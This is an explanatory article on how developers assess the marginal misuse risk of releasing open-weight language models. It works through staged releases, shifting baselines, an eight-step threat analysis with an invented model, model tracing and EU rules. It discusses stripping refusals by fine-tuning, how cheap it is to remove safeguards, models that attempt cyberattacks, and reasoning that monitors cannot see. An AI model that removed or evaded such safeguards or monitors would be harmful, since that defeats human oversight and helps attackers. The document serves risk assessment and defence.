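A service such as Tinker is an intermediate step because customers can fine-tune the model while the weights stay on the company's servers. Thinking Machines accepts that this allows more misuse than a service without fine-tuning but considers it less risky than publishing the weights.

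The company wants defenders to use the time before release to find weaknesses and repair their systems. It compares this to the private warning that security researchers give a software company before they publish a flaw. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune the model, as the winners of an American government contest did when they trained a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. Models improve quickly, so the access has to come early enough for what they learn to be useful.

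Thinking Machines says a model should move to the next stage only when the evidence supports it, and that the stages need not end with open weights. It has promised a more detailed framework, but it hasn't settled what evidence would be enough, what should stop a release, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without those criteria, an outsider can't tell whether a stage is a real test or a short delay.

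Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that the model would be available on Tinker first and the weights would follow the next week, after outsiders had finished safety testing. Customers could fine-tune the model straight away but had to wait for the public release to download their fine-tuned versions. The weights were still not on Hugging Face on 7 November, according to *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. By 1 December, Amazon was listing Inkling 2 Small among open-weight models.

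The company sensibly finished the outside tests before publishing the weights. But it announced when it expected to publish them before the tests were complete, which put some pressure on it to go ahead. A week is also too short to learn much about how people misuse a model or for many organisations to repair their systems.

Inkling 2 Small also had fewer obvious equals than Inkling. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 on a general index, 18 points more than Inkling-Small, and predicted that it would become the highest-scoring open model from outside China. Any argument that it added little risk would therefore have to rely mainly on comparisons with Chinese models. The new model no longer accepted audio, which removed at least one source of added risk.

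Thinking Machines published the weights of a much smaller model, Inkling 2 Mini, at its launch on 20 November. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*, an entry in a software directory, mentions internal safety tests and a comparison with four open models of similar size. The company also studied whether people can still monitor the model's reasoning. The question arises because the model runs its middle layers three times for every token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. This research is more relevant to keeping control of a model than to preventing its misuse.

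Inkling 2 Mini can run on a laptop. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports that it solved 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a programming test, more than any other open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The much larger Kimi K3 solved 68.5%. Inkling 2 Mini therefore didn't raise the best programming performance available from open models, but it did improve on what people could already run on a laptop. If its hacking skills follow the same pattern, a threat model that uses only the strongest open model as its baseline would miss this improvement.

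### When the baseline moves

If developers always compare a new model with the latest ones, risk can grow a great deal without any release appearing to add much. Suppose each release makes open models 5% more dangerous than the one before, and every developer considers 5% immaterial. If R₀ is the risk at the start, the risk after n releases is:

Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

After ten releases that each add 5%, the risk is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and after 15 it has more than doubled. No developer assessed this combined increase, although each assessed its own release correctly.

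Small steps are also difficult to measure. On a test with 500 questions, two equally capable models that score about 50% can differ by six percentage points by chance alone. A 5% improvement would be only 2.5 points. Results also vary with how companies run the tests. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling 2 Small scored 72.1% on DeepSWE, while Amazon reports 67.3%, perhaps because of a different version or set-up. The higher figure is about 7% above the lower one, which is a larger difference than the 5% step in the example. A finding of no material difference may just mean that the test was too imprecise to detect one.

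Open releases also help developers build later models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. Kimi K2.5 was also one of the models in Inkling's comparison table. An assessment that treats existing models as a fixed baseline leaves out this contribution. A complete estimate of marginal risk would include the later models that a release makes easier to build, though this seems hard to measure reliably.

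Developers can also apply a fixed threshold regardless of what their competitors have published. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss, in addition to comparing it with other open models. A fixed threshold stops small increases in risk from continuing indefinitely, as long as the developer doesn't raise it. But once a competitor has published a model above the threshold, a company that withholds a similar one gives up the benefits of release, while attackers can use the competitor's.

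Developers could instead compare every new model with the open models available on a fixed date, say 1 January 2026, and allow a total increase of 25%. If each release added 5% to the level of the one before, the total increase would be about 22% after the fourth release and about 28% after the fifth, so the fifth would fail. This would show the cumulative change, but someone has to choose the date and the limit, and the developer of the fifth model may reasonably object that its contribution was no larger than anyone else's.

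Thinking Machines' emphasis on defenders suggests a different reply, that danger need not rise with capability. If each release raised expected harm by 5% and better defences then cut it by 5%, the total after ten releases would be about 2.5% lower than at the start. That is possible in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. But it still needs evidence, and Thinking Machines acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to measure readiness.

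The moving baseline is a serious objection to using marginal risk alone, but it applies more to some developers than others. A company well behind the best open models can change little by withholding its own, while the company with the best open model sets the baseline for everyone else when it releases it. Developers can also change places quickly. Thinking Machines went from a model it described as short of the frontier to the top of the non-Chinese ranking in under four months.

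### Who sets the baseline now

Models from Chinese developers provide much of the capability baseline, although the best model depends on the test. The table shows the share of tasks solved in four of the programming tests that Amazon (2026) published on 1 December, when it launched its open-weight model Ergo.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GLM-5.3 | Inkling 2 Small | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
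| DeepSWE | 77.9% | 74.2% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 56.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 63.3% | 46.2% | 36.9% | 12.9% | 5.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 29.3% | 31.5% | 30.2% | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Amazon's own software engineering test | 58.6% | 65.4% | 44.3% | 51.3% | 28.1% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is far ahead on Terminal-Bench, so Ergo adds nothing to the frontier on that test. But on Amazon's own test, Ergo is the best open model by almost seven points. A developer can therefore often find a test on which its model adds nothing. For a fair assessment, evaluators have to choose tests for their connection to a particular harm before looking at the scores.

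The baseline for safeguards is lower. In the joint assessment by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The assessment did not cover the newer K3.1 Pro. A developer that took Kimi K3 as its baseline could publish a model of similar ability that attempted any cyberattack on request and still argue that it had added no risk.

Chinese developers publish some safety information, such as Z.ai's hacking scores for the unmodified GLM-5.3. Some other public figures come from competitors. For example, Inkling's model card reports FORTRESS results for Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. A company that wants a reliable baseline may have to remove the refusals from its rivals' models and test them itself, since an attacker would compare the models in that state.

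Amazon presents Ergo as a fast, cheap model that customers can run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. None of the 12 tests in Amazon's comparison table measures refusals, help with weapons or skill at cyberattacks, so the table can't be used to estimate Ergo's marginal risk. The next developer to compare its model with Ergo will need other evidence of what Ergo can do when misused.

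## A threat analysis for one model, step by step

To judge whether a release is safe, a developer needs a threat analysis of that particular model, because programming scores like Amazon's can't show this. A generic warning, such as "malicious users could remove the safeguards", applies to every open-weight model, so it gives no reason to publish one and withhold another. The decision depends on what the model can do, who would misuse it, which safeguards still work after the download, and what the same people could do without it.

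An analysis that can support a decision has eight steps:

1. Measure the model's capabilities with its safeguards off.
2. Name the actors, with their skill, money and hardware.
3. For each pair of actor and harm, identify the safeguard that still stands after the download.
4. Gather evidence of what it costs to remove that safeguard.
5. Work out what the actor could do without this model.
6. Estimate how these answers may change after release.
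7. Apply a decision rule fixed in advance.
8. Plan what people can watch for, and do, once the weights are public.

The rule comes seventh because it uses the earlier answers, but the developer should write it down before the tests begin.

### Capabilities and actors

The most detailed official guidance is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. The guidance is voluntary and, as far as public records show, never got past a second draft. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists no step after the consultation closed in March 2025.

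The guidance centres on threat profiles. Each profile names a harmful task, the actor who might attempt it, how that actor would use the model, and how harm would follow. One capability can appear in several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a government would use an automated search for software flaws in different ways.

The institute wants developers to write these profiles before training. This timing is especially important for open-weight models, because a developer can't filter data the model has already learned from.

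The institute recommends that evaluators get the best performance they can from the model in capability tests, including by fine-tuning it. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the scores. Quick tests come first, and slower, more realistic ones follow if the results are worrying or unclear.

The most direct of these is an uplift study, which needs many participants. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with only a search engine. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 200 people in each group, far more than Meta used in its hacking study of Llama 3. The institute also suggests looking closely at the best performers, since a few very successful novices could be dangerous even if the average hardly changes.

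"Malicious users" is too vague a description of the actors. For chemical and biological harm, the institute suggests three profiles of non-state actors: an organised violent group with some money and perhaps a laboratory, a single person with doctoral-level expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. It compares them by scientific skill, time, access to materials, and ability to use and modify AI models. For an open-weight release, the assessment of that ability should include the hardware they can buy or rent.

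### What survives the download

AISI, the British institute, has published a table of techniques for managing the risks of open weights. It sorts them into three groups:

- Model-based techniques are part of the weights or act on them: curating the training data, fine-tuning the model to resist tampering, and marking or tracing the model itself.
- Scaffolding-based techniques surround the model: content filters, monitoring tools, and watermarks or labels on what the model produces.
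- Procedural techniques are things the developer does: full-access audits, documentation, staged release, checking who the customers are, withdrawing and replacing a model, and deciding not to publish the weights of a high-risk model.

AISI also rates the techniques and describes the ratings as the best guesses of technical researchers on its safeguards team. The techniques it considers most important include data curation, which reduces the risk, and full-access audits, which measure the risk accurately enough to inform the decision to release. In a full-access audit, outside testers receive the weights and can fine-tune them, so they can test how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

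A single rating for each technique is a good starting point but isn't enough for the third step, because the value of a safeguard such as a content filter depends on who is using the model. So the analyst has to go through the list again for each harm.

Evidence of what it takes to remove safeguards is harder to find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that researchers measure attacks in training steps, examples, computing power or general effort, so their results are hard to compare. Most studies test only fine-tuning, although compressing a model to fit on cheaper hardware can also weaken its safeguards. For a threat analysis, it is more useful to know how much money, time, skill and data removal takes, and whether someone else has already published the resulting model.

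Results for one kind of model may not carry over to another. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on data filtering in open-weight protein models, which are specialised biology tools. The filtering was effective and selective but did not necessarily hold up against fine-tuning, whereas the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* had held up much better. A developer who relies on a filter therefore has to test it by attacking its own model.

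### Alternatives, and how the answer ages

The fifth step is to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends taking into account the models and other digital tools an actor already has, as well as the obstacles a model can't remove, such as controls on materials. The comparison should also cover combinations of models, because Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that an actor with both a weak unguarded model and a strong guarded one can complete harmful tasks that neither model would complete alone.

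The alternatives to a model also change over time. Open models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so a developer that publishes a model as capable as today's best closed models mainly brings a danger forward by those months. Having those months to prepare could be very valuable to defenders against hacking, but may matter much less for a harm with no good defence.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk the developer measures and the most risk it will accept, to allow for what attackers learn after release. The margin should be larger for harms that are more severe or less certain. The tuned model's score plus the margin must stay below the developer's limit.

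A developer can base the margin on experience. If outsiders raised an earlier model's score by eight points in the 18 months after its release, a margin of two points for the next model would be hard to defend. The institute also wants developers to compare their past predictions with what happened, which is possible only if they wrote down specific predictions.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) is an example of this practice. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. A developer could do the same on a smaller scale by predicting, for instance, that someone will publish a copy of its model with refusals removed within a week of release.

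### An invented model

Suppose a company wants to publish a language model called Alder. It runs on one data-centre processor, which anyone can rent. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and will publish an optional classifier with the weights. The table covers four harms, and all its figures are invented.

| Step | Vulnerable user of a companion app | Bulk fraud | Attacks on unpatched software | Help with a biological weapon |
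|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability with safeguards off | Warm and fluent, but too ready to agree with someone in distress | Writes convincing messages in many languages | Solves 55% of test attacks after malicious fine-tuning | Scores 44% on laboratory troubleshooting after malicious fine-tuning |
| 2. Actor | A distressed person who means no harm, and the company that runs the app | A gang with modest skill and a few thousand dollars | A criminal with some hacking experience and a rented processor | A small group with scientific training, ample money and a laboratory |
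| 3. Safeguard still standing | Trained behaviour, plus the app's classifier if it has one | Refusals, against beginners only | Refusals, against beginners only | The data filter, until someone restores the knowledge |
| 4. Cost of removal | The user doesn't try, but the app's company may weaken the behaviour by accident | Minutes, once someone publishes a stripped copy | Minutes, once someone publishes a stripped copy | A few hundred dollars of computing, plus expert help to choose documents |
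| 5. Without this model | Other companion apps, some better protected | Other open models, almost as good | The best open model solves 52% | The best open model scores 40% |
| 6. Change after release | Companies retrain and compress the model | Running costs fall, so gangs send more | Attempts get cheaper, while owners install fixes | Better tools and training could add 12 points in two years |
| 7. Decision rule | At least 99% of replies are safe in the form users meet | Cuts the cost of a fraud campaign by less than 10% | No more than 5 points above the best open model, and defenders get it 90 days early | Tuned score plus margin stays below 50% |
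| 8. Afterwards | Collect reports from apps and publish corrected versions | Share warnings with banks and phone companies | Look for copies advertised for hacking and warn software makers | Support screening of orders for synthetic genetic material |
| Result | Passes only with a good classifier | Passes | Passes after the delay | Fails |

**The companion app.** Here the model's trained behaviour and the app's classifier do nearly all the work. As published, Alder gives safe replies in 99.5% of test conversations with people in distress. After the app's company fine-tunes it to be a more affectionate companion, with no harmful examples, the figure falls to 96%. If the company adds a classifier that catches 80% of the unsafe replies, the share of unsafe replies that reach users is:

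4% × (1 − 0.80) = 0.8%

The app therefore reaches 99.2% and passes. With a classifier that catches only 70%, it would reach 98.8% and fail. It would also fail with Meta's older Llama Guard 2, assuming the rate at which that classifier missed unsafe replies about self-harm in Meta's tests. In a million conversations like those in the test, the better classifier would still let through 8,000 of the 40,000 unsafe replies.

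Alder's developer can only partly control this harm. It can test the model after the kind of fine-tuning that app companies do, publish the test so those companies can repeat it, and tell them plainly that the classifier is necessary. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance covers deliberate misuse and excludes accidents like this one, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still miss the harm.

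**Fraud.** The institute recommends breaking each harm into the chain of tasks it requires and asking which tasks the model helps with. A fraud gang has to find victims, persuade them, collect the money and hide it. Suppose persuasion accounts for 20% of the gang's costs, and Alder makes it 10% cheaper than the best existing open model does. The whole campaign then costs only 2% less. Alder therefore passes, though many small reductions like this can add up.

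Staged release is worthwhile for unpatched software because a fix already exists and victims only need to install it. If defenders use early access to find exposed machines, and owners fix half of the remaining ones every 30 days, only one in eight is still exposed after 90 days. Many owners ignore warnings and new flaws keep appearing, which reduces the benefit. But the delay still reduces harm, even if every attacker has a copy of Alder without refusals.

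For the biological weapon, it makes no difference whether the published model refuses 90% or 99.9% of dangerous requests, because the assumed group can remove the refusals and leave out the classifier. The decision depends on what the model can do without either. The data filter matters only to the extent that it keeps the score down after the company has tried to restore the missing knowledge. Alder scores 44%, and 44 + 12 = 56, which is above the limit of 50.

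The score is only a stand-in for the real danger, so the company would have a better basis for its decision if it had also run an uplift study on a harmless task of similar difficulty.

One failure is enough to stop the release, because a company can't publish weights for app developers and withhold them from everyone else. It could instead run Alder as a hosted service, or filter the data more strictly and train again, which would be expensive. Its managers would probably object that the best open model already scores 40%, only four points less. With the same margin added, that model would also exceed 50%, so withholding Alder might delay the danger without preventing it. This objection is reasonable, but the company should have considered it when writing the rule, because the rule doesn't constrain managers if they can add an exception after seeing the score.

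### Tracking modified models

After release, the developer gets its information mainly from what other people publish. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends keeping a channel through which people can report misuse, working with hosting sites on versions made for harmful purposes, and promising not to take legal action against researchers who test the model in good faith. It also recommends planning how evidence of misuse will affect the developer's next release.

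To learn what happened to a model after its release, a developer has to recognise altered copies of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes three methods for doing this, none of which is ready for general use.

A watermark in the weights is a hidden pattern or an unusual behaviour that identifies the model. Common changes, such as fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model, can make current watermarks undetectable.

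Heritage inference compares the weights of two models statistically to determine whether one descends from the other, and it needs no mark. Mapping every relationship on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and new models arrive every day. A developer looking only for descendants of its own model would need just one comparison per model, and each takes little computing. *Beyond the Binary* counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. The method still has trouble with merged models, models trained on another model's output, and people who hide where a model came from.

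Proof of training would let a developer show cryptographically that it trained a model in a certain way, for example without a certain kind of data. Outsiders could then check a claim about filtering without seeing the data. The calculations currently require far too much computing power to be practical for models with billions of parameters and trillions of words of training data.

AISI compares tracing a model to fingerprinting, which people can evade with some effort but which still helps investigators. AISI thinks the main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt it. Tracing would show how soon stripped copies appear and how widely they spread, which would improve the estimates for the next model. It can't find copies that people keep on private computers, and the most dangerous users have the most reason to keep theirs there.

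### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes parts of such an analysis compulsory for the most capable models. Constantin notes that the Act's open-source exemption, which covers part of Article 53, doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, its developer must run evaluations that include adversarial tests, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

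These duties are the same for open and closed models, but after an open release a company learns of an incident only if someone reports it, and protecting the model against theft serves little purpose.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling the companies that build on a model about its risks, because open models are hard to monitor after release. Most of the work in the eight steps therefore comes before publication.

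The Code also covers who makes the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must describe these assignments in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company is more likely to follow its decision rule under commercial pressure if the person who checks the result isn't also responsible for meeting the launch date.

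The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks after enforcement began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

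The AI Office can also order a company to take a model off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Existing copies of an open model would stay in use, so the power to evaluate it before release is much more valuable than the power to withdraw it.

### The steps developers leave out

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* provides the best evidence of what developers report. Its researchers took the ten organisations whose models people downloaded most from Hugging Face and that had released a model in 2025, then read the documentation for each one's most popular model of that year. They looked for five kinds of safety work specific to open weights:

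| Safety work | Developers that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Curating training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Tracking or identifying copies | 0 |

OpenAI was the only developer that reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. Of the six mentions of data curation, two are only one to three sentences long, and some describe safety work late in training instead of filtering the original data. The results were similar for image and video models that people often use for deepfakes, where data curation was the only work any developer mentioned.

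The researchers caution that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. A company may test a model and keep the results private, or see no reliable method worth using. But an outsider deciding whether to build on the model can't tell which happened. The count stops in October 2025. Since then, Thinking Machines has tested Inkling with its refusals removed, and several companies have released models in stages, so developers probably do somewhat better on those two points now.

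The survey didn't cover named actors, forecasts or decision rules, so the evidence on those comes from individual releases. Meta's 2026 framework describes its actors fairly well. Developers publish decision rules much less often. For example, OpenAI hasn't disclosed its biology thresholds, and Thinking Machines hasn't finished its release criteria. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models with no public assessment against its own safety framework.

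Forecasts of how a model's risk will change after release seem to be the rarest of all. None of the developers discussed here has published a numerical one, perhaps because forecasting is difficult and a wrong forecast is embarrassing. But a developer that releases weights without publishing a forecast still implicitly predicts that attackers will not improve the model enough to matter.
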